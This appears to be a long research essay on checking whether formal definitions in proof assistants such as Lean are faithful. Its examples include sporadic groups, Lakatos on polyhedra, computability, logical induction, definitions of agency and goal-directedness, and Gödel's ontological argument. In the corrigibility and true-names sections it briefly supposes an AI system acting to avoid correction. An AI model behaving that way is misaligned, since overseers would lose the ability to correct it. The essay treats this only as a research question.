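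By contrast, an error that makes the list too long doesn't prevent a proof. If someone adds 15 to the list of primes, every prime below 20 is still on it. Likewise, if the definition of one sporadic group also fitted every group with more than a million elements, the classification would be much easier to prove and nearly worthless. The proof is therefore good evidence that nothing is missing, but not that every entry is as narrow as it should be. Reviewers of the 5,600 lines could save time by looking mainly for entries that are too broad.

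Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups could also be compared with somebody else's. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that they are simple and have the right number of elements. A proof that each of these is isomorphic to the group of the same name in Tau Ceti would rule out most mistakes in Tau Ceti's definitions of those 15 groups, which do not include the Monster.

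Axiom also found mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typos, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were more noteworthy. This supports the objection, because it suggests that an AI system tends to discover that a statement is false when it has to prove it.

### A theorem about spaces that might not exist

In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about their own Lean code and examine its weaknesses more closely. Their theorem concerns positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, curved spaces with a great deal of extra structure. Every known complete example belongs to a family called the Wolf spaces, and the conjecture is that there are no others.

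The main condition in the definition of these spaces is very restrictive in eight or more dimensions, but every four-dimensional space with a consistent orientation satisfies it, so mathematicians use a different condition in four dimensions. If someone forgot this and used the main condition throughout, the theorem would imply that a four-dimensional sphere with a slight dent is symmetric, which is false. Nobody could prove this version of the theorem, and the failure would lead them to the mistake in the definition.

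The Lean code has about 240,000 lines and about 500 definitions that are not in Mathlib. GPT-6-Astra reviewed a sample of 50 and classified seven as needing deep review. Daura Serrano and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of the full set would take significant work to verify, although scaling up from seven in 50 gives about 70. The code also assumes up to 17 results from earlier papers without proving them.

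Their main worry is that the theorem might be vacuous, which could happen in two ways. Perhaps no space satisfies the definitions as written in Lean, so the theorem applies to nothing. Or one of the assumed results could be false as written, and then nobody could ever use the theorem, because it applies only if all of them hold. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would rule out the first possibility, but they have not done this. They could skip it because they formalized only the claim that the spaces are symmetric.

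Instead, they looked for problems by having a GPT-6-Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove the theorem in the next dimension up, where they did not believe a proof was within reach, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumed results. This is a clever test because empty definitions or contradictory assumptions would make the next case provable too. The agent failed to prove the higher-dimensional case, but it found errors in two of the 48 results that the code assumed at the time. One was wrong in the original literature, and the other did not match its source.

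Daura Serrano and colleagues corrected both errors and then replaced most of the 48 assumptions with proofs. When they compared the code with their manuscript, they found small errors in the manuscript, which they would not have expected if the formal theory were vacuous. They conclude that several things would have to "conspire" for a serious mistake to remain, since wrong definitions would have to support a huge amount of normal-looking mathematics. They think such a mistake is no more likely than an error in their ordinary written proof.

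That argument seems reasonable, but the two errors also show its limits. They were in the code at the end of the first phase of development, and only an agent searching for problems found them. The proof had followed a route that people had already worked out, and an AI system that follows such a route may never detect that a definition is empty or an assumption is false.

### How much is one proof worth?

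In both cases people had good reason to believe the theorem before anyone formalized it. People can check a definition with a test theorem, which is a claim they already know to be true or false of the target concept. For example, it should be possible to prove from a definition of "even" that 6 is even, and the mistaken definition with 4 in place of 2 would fail this test.

Suppose again that 5 of 50 candidate definitions are faithful. This time, the theorem is true under all the faithful definitions and under 10% of the unfaithful ones, and a perfect prover proves it wherever it is true. By the odds rule, a proof multiplies the odds that a definition is faithful by 100% divided by 10%, or 10. If a second test theorem has the same rates and is independent of the first, it multiplies them by 10 again. These are the average numbers of definitions left:

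| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| First theorem proved | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Both theorems proved | 5 | 0.45 | 92% |

This is the strongest form of the objection. The same kind of selection lowered the faithful share in the earlier example, but here it raises that share ninefold with just two theorems. The results differ because the researcher only hoped the earlier theorem was true, and it was usually false under the faithful definitions.

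The strength of the evidence still depends on the prover. The weak prover in the earlier example was ten times as likely to prove a true theorem under an unfaithful definition as under a faithful one. This would cancel the effect of the first test and leave the faithful share at 10%, so the proof would not be evidence that the definition is right.

The calculation also depends on the researcher being right about the test theorem. If the theorem is false of the target concept, a perfect prover will eliminate every definition that correctly makes it false. Such a mistake was unlikely with the classification of finite simple groups, because mathematicians had checked much of it over decades. It is more likely when somebody is still trying to find out whether the theorem is true.

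The two theorems must also be independent, meaning that an unfaithful definition that passes the first test is no more likely than other unfaithful definitions to pass the second. If the second theorem follows from the first, every definition that passes the first test also passes the second, so the faithful share stays at 53% no matter how many such corollaries are proved.

Vacuous definitions also invalidate the calculation, because they pass every test of a general claim. If five of the 45 unfaithful definitions were vacuous, no number of these tests could raise the faithful share above 50%. So at least one test theorem has to state that something meets the definition.

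### Learning from a counterexample or banning it

So far the definitions have stayed fixed while people tested them. In practice, mathematicians often revise a definition when a proof fails, and this can improve it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how this happens in an essay written as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in footnotes. The class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solid shapes with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

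V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof based on one that Cauchy published in the early 19th century. He imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. He then divides it into triangles and takes them away one at a time, keeping track of corners − edges + faces.

The pupils then find shapes that break the formula. One of them, Delta, responds each time by changing the definition of "polyhedron". In Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the definition goes through these stages:

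| What counts as a polyhedron | Counterexample | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|
| A solid whose surface consists of polygons | A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 4 |
| A surface made of polygons | Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share an edge | 3 |
| The same, but only two polygons meet at each edge, and one can get from any polygon to any other without passing through a corner | A star-shaped solid with 12 star-shaped faces | −6 |
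| The same, but the sides of a polygon can't cross each other | A picture frame | 0 |
| The same, but through any point in space, some plane cuts the shape in a single polygon | A cylinder | 1 |

Delta excludes the cylinder by insisting that an edge must have two ends. Each change to the definition keeps the formula true, and Delta presents each as what "polyhedron" had always meant. Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This would end the argument by putting the conclusion into the definition, as `obeys` did in the Lean example about corrigibility. According to a footnote, the mathematician Richard Baltzer seriously proposed something very similar in 1860.

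Lakatos calls Delta's method "monster-barring". The teacher in his dialogue complains that it can remove any counterexample, but always ad hoc. The new conditions can also exclude shapes that nobody had a problem with. For example, the rule about planes that the French mathematician Jonquières used in 1890 to exclude the picture frame also excludes some ordinary polyhedra with dents.

Another pupil in *Proofs and Refutations (II)* proposes to claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. He openly restricts the theorem instead of changing what "polyhedron" means. The teacher points out that he may have given up too much. An L-shaped block is not convex, but it has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, so the formula still holds for it.

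Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. A picture frame with one face removed will not stretch flat, because it has a hole through the middle. The proof relied on this stretching step, and nobody had noticed that it could fail. The remedy is to make the step a condition of the theorem, so that the formula applies only to polyhedra that do stretch flat once a face is removed. Currie describes the same move for cases where the counterexample contradicts none of the stated premises. The proof must then have a hidden premise, which mathematicians have to find and add to the theorem.

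Both methods add a condition after a failure so that the proof goes through, and a record of an AI agent's edits might look much the same in either case. Only Lakatos's condition explains why the formula fails for the picture frame, and it can also matter elsewhere. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes Lakatos's advice to check whether the new concept appears in the proofs of other theorems. The concept did well in this case because, as Corfield notes, the polyhedra that satisfy the formula turned out to be those that can be deformed into a sphere, and mathematicians had good reasons to care about those.

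The theorem that prompted a revision can't count as evidence for the new definition, since the revision was designed to make that theorem provable. The evidence has to come from other theorems, preferably ones nobody had in mind during the revision. Corfield doubts that Lakatos's method describes most of mathematics, and complains that Lakatos gives no clue how concepts change once a theory has been axiomatized. That omission matters more now that AI agents revise definitions in Lean files.

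AI may also have weakened an older sign that a new concept was a good one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis argues that solving a big conjecture used to certify a conceptual innovation, because people could rarely do it without one. An AI system that can complete such a proof with clumsy concepts breaks this link. In terms of the odds rule, a hard proof used to be much more likely with good concepts than with bad ones, and a powerful prover brings the two likelihoods closer together. This affects new concepts more than old ones, because no prover, however powerful, can prove the classification of finite simple groups from a list that omits the Monster.

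### When different definitions agree

Sometimes people define a concept in several ways and then prove that the definitions are equivalent. A famous case is computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define which functions on whole numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a system for writing and applying functions. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The three definitions look very different, but by 1937 mathematicians had proved that they define exactly the same functions.

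This is good evidence because unfaithful definitions would probably have gone wrong in different ways. An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, was too narrow. Roughly, these are the functions that a program can calculate if it fixes the length of every loop before the loop starts. They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly everything else in ordinary arithmetic. But in the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that grows too fast to be one of them, although anyone can calculate its values by following simple rules. The long list of functions that fit the definition had not shown that it was wide enough.

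Agreement between definitions is weaker evidence when they have a common origin. Suppose one person defines an even number as a multiple of 4, and another defines it as a number whose half is a multiple of 2. Lean will accept a proof that the two definitions are equivalent, but both wrongly exclude 6. An AI system could produce hundreds of equivalent versions of one mistaken definition, and the proofs of equivalence would add no evidence that it is right. The agreement between the computability definitions is stronger evidence because they began from different ideas, though their inventors knew some of each other's work.

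Bessis describes a smaller convergence from his own research. He invented a concept that helped him solve a classical conjecture, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction from a different branch of mathematics. That is a good sign that the concept is worth having. But the concept had no everyday idea to match, so it couldn't be faithful or unfaithful in the way a definition of computability can.

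The convergence of definitions did not persuade everyone about computability either. Gödel thought Church's proposal unsatisfactory, and later credited Turing with the analysis that convinced him. Turing started from how a person calculates, looking at a few symbols at a time, remembering a limited amount and changing one thing before moving on. Gödel could compare each of these assumptions with the informal idea of computation, which a proof of equivalence does not make possible.

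### Logical induction

Agent foundations has at least one definition that supports impressive theorems. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Someone can be unsure whether a 500-digit number is prime, even though the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. The 2016 paper *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them.

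The standard treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every claim, and a share in a claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a reasonably fast program that buys and sells shares at the day's prices. On each day, its holdings have one possible value for each way the open questions could turn out, given the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

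Many properties that researchers had wanted follow from this one condition. The price of each claim settles on a final value over time, and these final prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list an endless series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them prices near 1, often long before the proofs are found. If no fast method can predict certain digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

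The proofs mostly work by finding a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing theorems from an endless series below 0.9. A trader could buy a share each time and collect 1 when the proof arrived, making at least 0.1 per share. If the trader limited how much it had at stake at any one time, its profits could grow without limit while its losses stayed bounded. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making this mistake.

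This is much better evidence than a proof about a definition of corrigibility that has obedience built in. The condition does not mention π or the laws of probability, so the theorems do more than repeat it. It is also not vacuous, because Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets it, although the algorithm is far too slow to be practical.

However, the theorems should raise the odds that the definition is right by less than independent tests would. They follow from the same condition, often by the same kind of argument, and Garrabrant and colleagues knew many of the properties they wanted before they found that condition.

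The theorems are also about the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, so no theorem that follows from the condition alone can guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. A reasoner could be certain that 0 = 1 for the first million days and still qualify, as long as it behaved well afterwards. That may be acceptable in an account of what ideal reasoning tends towards, but not in an account of reasoning well by a deadline.

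## Why are definitions of agency and goals harder to check?

Researchers in agent foundations have no agreed definition of an agent and few theorems that everyone expects a good definition to imply. The people who formalized the finite simple groups could compare their definitions with published ones, and they knew beforehand which theorems should be true. Cryptographers could also attack real software, but researchers in agent foundations disagree about whether experiments would help.

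### A definition that makes everything an agent

Many people in AI safety start from the economists' account, in which an agent maximizes expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. People usually defend this account with coherence arguments, according to which anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. An AI system much more intelligent than people would presumably have corrected any such mistake that people could notice. On this reasoning, we should think of it as maximizing expected utility, and systems that do so are dangerous.

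Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Suppose we know a system's policy, which is the rule that determines its action after every possible history. A history here is everything that has happened so far. Now define the utility of action a after history h as

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

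The system scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can do better.

For example, take a robot arm that twitches left or right at each step, following a list of coin flips that somebody recorded in advance. If the first three entries are left, left and right, these are the possible scores:

| What the arm does | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Left, left, right (what the robot does) | 3 |
| Any sequence that differs at one step | 2 |
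| Any sequence that differs at two steps | 1 |
| Right, right, left | 0 |

The robot gets the highest possible score, so it counts as an agent. The same construction works for any other system, and the general theorem takes only a few lines of Lean:

```
def IsAgent {History Action : Type} (policy : History → Action) : Prop :=
  ∃ U : History → Action → Nat,
    ∀ h a, a ≠ policy h → U h a < U h (policy h)

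theorem everything_is_an_agent {History Action : Type} [DecidableEq Action]
    (policy : History → Action) : IsAgent policy :=
  ⟨fun h a => if a = policy h then 1 else 0, by intro h a ha; simp [ha]⟩
```

Under this definition, a system is an agent if some utility function ranks the system's action above every alternative after every history. The last line uses Shah's utility function, so Lean only has to check that 0 is less than 1.

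This definition is so wide that "this training method produces agents" becomes trivial to prove. It is more tempting than the earlier example, in which a system was corrigible if it stopped at least once, because it looks like standard economics. The standard theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does have content, but most of its axioms are about choices between gambles. Shah points out that if the world is deterministic and we see only what a system did, the axioms require only that its preferences be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). An observer can always meet this requirement by assuming that the system preferred whatever happened to everything that didn't.

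The argument for danger therefore uses "maximizes utility" in two senses. A very intelligent AI system would maximize some utility function, but only because everything does. The claim that utility maximizers are dangerous is plausible only if the phrase excludes things like the twitching robot. Carnap found the same kind of mixture behind Hempel's absurd result about confirmation. A proof assistant would help somewhat, because anyone who used `IsAgent` for both claims could not prove that utility maximizers are dangerous.

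Shah argues only against the idea that intelligence by itself implies goal-directed behaviour. People might still build goal-directed systems for other reasons, which he treats as a separate question.

### What a narrower utility function changes

We can make the definition less trivial by limiting what utility can depend on. Suppose it depends only on the arm's current position, with value u(L) for left and u(R) for right, added up over the three steps. The robot's total is then 2u(L) + u(R). If u(L) is larger, the robot would have done better to stay on the left throughout, and if u(R) is larger, it would have done better to stay on the right. Its behaviour is optimal only if the two values are equal, in which case every sequence is optimal. If we also exclude utility functions that assign every sequence the same total, the twitching robot is no longer an agent, though a robot that always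 holds its arm to the left still is.

But it is easy to undo this restriction by accident. If utility can depend on the time as well as the position, we can assign 1 to moving left at the first step, left at the second and right at the third, and 0 to everything else, which makes the twitching robot an agent again. It is normal to include the time in a description of the world, and the definition would still compile in Lean.

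The restriction can also exclude too much. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come back, ending up where they started with less money. If utility could depend only on final location and bank balance, the trip would look like a mistake, although the traveller may have wanted to see Paris.

A useful definition has to let utility depend on some facts and not others, and people have to choose which. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that all agents try to acquire resources. She could keep restricting the utility function until the proof worked, for example by requiring that it depend only on the distant future and that extra resources always help. Each restriction might be reasonable by itself, but the theorem would cover only systems that meet all of them, and the proof would be no evidence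 that future AI systems will.

### A reply from defenders of coherence arguments

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people assume. She argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that it depends on a system's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are enjoying themselves and the other because they can't agree where to go. The cars behave identically, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

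In her example with an AI system, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes nobody can attend, when it could have kept unrestricted access for $5. If the assistant's internal preferences are for saving money and having a better membership, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. The assistant, or the people who made it, would then have a reason to fix this.

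Grace guesses that such corrections would usually produce a less wasteful, more goal-directed version of the original system, and rarely something that wants only to twitch in a particular pattern. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Grace's argument is a good reason not to treat Shah's construction as reassurance about AI. It is less helpful to someone who needs a definition, because they would then have to define "internal preferences", and Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what inside a system would count as a preference. Her argument is also about what is likely to happen when people build and modify AI systems, which a proof assistant can't check.

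Researchers disagree about which theorems about agency have been proved. The post *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. People often cite "coherence theorems" for this claim, a mistake that the post says had gone uncorrected for more than a decade. If the post is right, some researchers have been judging definitions of agency by a theorem that nobody had proved.

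### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, concedes that every object maximizes some utility function, but argues that if modelling something as a utility maximizer is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person doing the modelling. This separates the twitching robot from a chess program quite well. The robot's utility function is just its list of twitches in another form, so we would need to know the next twitch before the function could predict it. By contrast, "it is trying to win" helps predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before.

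MacDermott and colleagues formalize a similar idea as a measure. On their definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it optimizes that function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the example of a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze to explain the definition.

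Suppose the mouse comes to ten forks and turns towards the cheese at nine of them. If it turns at random, the probability of this exact record is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it heads for the cheese 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. The second assumption makes the record about 40 times as probable, which is a good reason to say that the mouse wants the cheese.

But if the cheese was always on the left, "the mouse likes turning left" would fit equally well. We could tell these two goals apart by moving the cheese, but there are many others. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later, and whether it would go for the protein or the rest of the cheese if someone separated them. No list of experiments would tell every possible goal apart, so somebody has to decide which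 differences matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which the definition gives strange results unless someone adds conditions to it. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse is doing as well as possible. A stone can't move, so it too does as well as it can at reaching the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, which may deal with the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard answer with a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Its choices affect where it goes in the meantime but not where it ends up, and whether the mouse "affects" its utility depends on how we write the model.

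A second mouse makes the problem much harder. If both want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, since real AI systems deal with people and other AI systems.

Xu and Rivera instead trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from the internal activity of AI models, using examples of models trained with sparse and dense feedback. This avoids calculating ideal behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard think it has the same trouble separating one goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

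They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. The first part seems too strong. Once we have chosen the two models of the mouse, anyone can recalculate the factor of 40 and get the same answer. But the calculation doesn't determine which models to compare, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a definition of agency by its fit. A researcher could choose a model because it makes her theorem provable, find that it fits the systems she tested, and never learn that another model would have fitted just as well and made the theorem false.

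### True names

A definition that fits today's systems could also fail for far more capable ones. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, calls a definition that would still hold for them a "true name". In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he describes it as a mathematical formulation robust enough to withstand a lot of optimization pressure. He offers it as an answer to people who think every measure must eventually fail under Goodhart's law.

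His example is a device that handles secret information and gives off a faint radio signal. The designers might try to make the signal useless to spies by ensuring that it has zero correlation with the secret, but an uncorrelated signal can still reveal information about it. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is the secret squared. The correlation is zero because the signal is the same for −1 as for 1. Yet a spy who receives a 0 knows the secret, and one who receives a 1 has an even chance of guessing it. Overall, the spy will be right two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third without the signal.

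A better requirement is zero mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in any form, and it is zero only if the signal has the same probabilities whatever the secret is. In that case, no analysis of the signal can beat guessing without seeing it, even with unlimited computing power. This definition therefore captures the intuitive meaning of "reveals nothing".

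Wentworth wants similar definitions of human values or corrigibility, and he thinks the search for them leads to more basic concepts such as optimization, goals and abstraction. For a definition to pass his "acid test" for a true name, researchers must show, by experiment as well as proof, that anything meeting it also behaves in the other ways people associate with the concept. He also expects true names to be fairly easy to recognise, because the same formulation should turn up in many different examples.

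With mutual information, the mathematical half of this test can be done before anyone relies on the definition. A single theorem covers every spy who receives the signal, so nobody has to describe in advance what the spies might try. But the theorem covers only the signal that the designers thought of. If the device also hums, and the hum depends on the secret, a spy could learn about the secret by listening to the hum, even if the mutual information between the secret and the radio signal is zero. The proofs about SSH had a similar gap, because the model left out the length field.

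A comparable theorem about corrigibility would be harder to prove. The pressure would come from the AI system itself, so the theorem would have to cover everything the system might do to avoid correction. This requires a model of the system's options, and a more capable system is more likely to find an option the model leaves out.

The empirical half can only use existing optimizers. Zero correlation would pass every test against spies who look only for correlations, but fail once a spy tried something more sophisticated. Similarly, a definition of corrigibility could work for every existing AI system and fail for the first one that was much better at planning. Failing a test would be a good reason to reject a definition, but passing would be only weak evidence that the definition works for more capable systems than those tested.

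Wentworth grants that people can succeed without a true name. One-time pads, which encrypt a message with a random key used only once, looked secure long before anyone could prove it. But people have also got encryption badly wrong many times, and he worries that without the right definition we wouldn't notice a mistake about AI until it was too late.

### Do researchers already know enough?

If theorems can't show that a definition of agency is faithful, experiments may not be able to either. In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he can't see how experiments would be relevant to his work. Powerful agents don't exist, and he thinks it would be too dangerous to create one for an experiment. He also thinks that current AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He says that in ordinary science people observe something and look for the underlying laws, whereas with AI they already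 know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to work out what will happen.

Altair thinks the answers are already contained in what people know, just as axioms and definitions already determine whether a conjecture is true. He doesn't mean that anyone could find them by thinking alone. He argues that Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine, but that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before electronic computers, could have. Researchers today have spent their lives among agents, and he thinks this is enough experience to start from.

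An anonymous critic commenting on *Agent foundations* argues that for every mathematical model that captures something important about the world, a huge number of similar-looking ones don't, and only observation can show which kind you have. Researchers can study humans and run cheap experiments on current AI models. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first very powerful AI systems, which will probably be messy too.

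The critic also suspects that computation, Altair's model for the field, was unusually easy to formalize. The reason is that people have failed to find simple definitions for many other ideas that seem intuitive. We hear about the mathematical concepts that proved useful and forget the rest, so computation may be an unrepresentative example. Assuming that agency is like computation takes for granted that agency will formalize well, which is the question at issue.

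The commenter aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts came from philosophical and mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Turing's machines. Most experiments also lead nowhere, and a low success rate may be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested them against observations and discarded the ones that failed.

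Altair replied that he hadn't meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match the world closely enough, and he expects to apply his theory once he has one. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have a theory to test. He also said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which brings him closer to his critics than the original post suggests.

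The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Altair seems right that a half-formed definition may not predict anything worth measuring. But the critic's selection argument is strong because it applies to individual definitions as well as to whole fields. A researcher guided only by theorems will tend to keep the definitions that lead to theorems, and she needs other evidence to recognize when those definitions are wrong. She can get some of it from existing systems. If a definition implies that a chess program is not goal-directed, or that a stone is, we can notice the problem without building anything dangerous.

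The history of computation is a less clear example than Altair suggested. He wrote that Turing had been trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, though he said he wasn't very confident about this. Two commenters doubted it, and one recalled from a biography that Turing had defined computation to solve a problem in pure logic. If the commenters are right, Turing had an advantage that agent foundations lacks, because he had a precise question and could tell when his definition had allowed him to answer it.

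Researchers can get some evidence from AI systems they already have. Cole Wyeth, a commenter, said he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at approximating an idealized method of prediction from the theory of universal AI, and that this appeared to be true. He called the connection between the theory and current AI very loose, and his prediction tests a theory of learning more than a definition of agency.

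### How researchers use AI for this work

AI systems that can prove famous conjectures have been much less useful in agent foundations, judging by the few accounts available. In March 2026, someone posted the question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research?* on the forum LessWrong. One researcher replied that a colleague tried to hand work to language models at least once a day on average. The models were most useful, the researcher said, as "Google Search Plus Plus", meaning they could find known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they could combine a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless, because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

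The discussion continued after Anthropic released Fable and OpenAI released Sol, two stronger models. Researchers said that coding help had improved dramatically even before Fable, and that AI could now write simple empirical tests well. For everything else, they said, it was "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". They said it was too early to tell whether the new models were better at novel theory, but the models were definitely better at what earlier ones had already done fairly well. These replies come mainly from one small team, and other researchers may have had more success.

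Researchers in a neighbouring field, the theory of machine learning, report much more progress. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) say that AI tools can now develop and write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. The difference may arise because their field has standard definitions, so a researcher can sketch a proof without first deciding what its terms mean.

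These accounts suggest that people still write most of the definitions in agent foundations, so AI provers have had little opportunity to select bad ones. But AI could influence which definitions researchers choose without writing any itself. If it helps mainly with problems that resemble known mathematics, researchers will make faster progress with definitions close to existing theories, such as expected utility, than with unfamiliar ones. Some would probably choose the familiar definitions for that reason, whether or not they were more faithful.

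## Has automated proof been used to compare many definitions?

At least three projects have used automated proof to compare many versions of an idea. One studied an argument for the existence of God, another studied the ranking of uncertain outcomes, and a third studied simple algebraic equations. They relied mostly on older software, namely automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules, and programs that search for counterexamples. Language models contributed little until 2026.

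### Gödel's ontological argument

In spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel asked Dana Scott, another logician, to preserve some of his papers, including a brief formal argument for the existence of God. According to Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Scott soon presented a slightly modified version at a seminar and is still embarrassed about doing so, because Gödel had asked for confidentiality.

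The argument uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and possible if it is true in at least one. Gödel's basic concept is a "positive" property, roughly one that a perfect being would have, which he left undefined but gave axioms for. A being is Godlike if it has every positive property, and the argument is meant to prove that such a being necessarily exists.

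Gödel defined necessary existence in terms of essence. In his manuscript, a property Y is an essence of x if Y entails every property that x has. (Y entails Z if, in every possible world, everything with Y also has Z.) Scott's version adds the requirement that x has Y.

Without that clause, the axioms contradict each other. Nothing has the property of not being identical to itself, so this property trivially entails every other property, which makes it an essence of everything. On Gödel's definition, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences belongs to something in every possible world. Since nothing can have this property, nothing can exist necessarily. But one of Gödel's axioms is that necessary existence is positive, and his axioms also imply that every positive property could belong to something.

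Philosophers missed the inconsistency in Gödel's original axioms for about 40 years. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the axioms prove both that God exists and that God doesn't. The theorem prover Leo-II found the inconsistency in 2013, and Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, note that it reached the empty property by "blind-guessing". People then needed a long time to understand the result. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, describe rebuilding the result in the proof assistant Isabelle.

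### Variants that avoid modal collapse

Scott's version is consistent, but it has the unwanted consequence that everything true is necessarily true, which is called modal collapse. If it rained this morning, for example, then it had to rain. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already noticed this, and theorem provers quickly confirmed it. Anyone who thinks some things could have turned out differently will count modal collapse against Scott's version.

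C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each proposed a version that avoids it. This table is based on the account by Kirchner and colleagues:

| Version | Main change | Modal collapse? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's manuscript | | Yes, along with everything else | The axioms are contradictory |
| Scott | A thing must have its own essence | Yes | Nothing could have been otherwise |
| Anderson | A property and its opposite can both fail to be positive, and "essence" and "Godlike" have new definitions | No | There could be several Godlike beings |
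| Fitting | "Positive" applies to the set of things that have a property | No | "Positive" no longer has its ordinary meaning |

Fitting's change depends on the difference between a concept and the things it picks out. "The tallest person in the room" is one concept, but it picks out different people in different circumstances. If "positive" applies only to fixed sets of things, and honesty is positive, then anyone who is honest must be honest in every possible world. This is strange, since we usually admire honest people partly because they could have lied.

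Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019), in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, found that Anderson's and Fitting's versions are closely related, although they look very different. In both, the positive properties form an ultrafilter once we replace each property with the set of things that have it. Roughly, an ultrafilter is a consistent collection that contains exactly one of each property and its opposite.

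Earlier this year, Odifreddi and Gomes argued that modal collapse is unavoidable if the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. Benzmüller (2026) refuted this in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* with a counterexample that has two possible worlds and one individual. The positive properties in each world are the ones the individual has there, so the individual is Godlike in both. If it rains only in the second world, "it is raining" is true there but not necessary, so there is no modal collapse.

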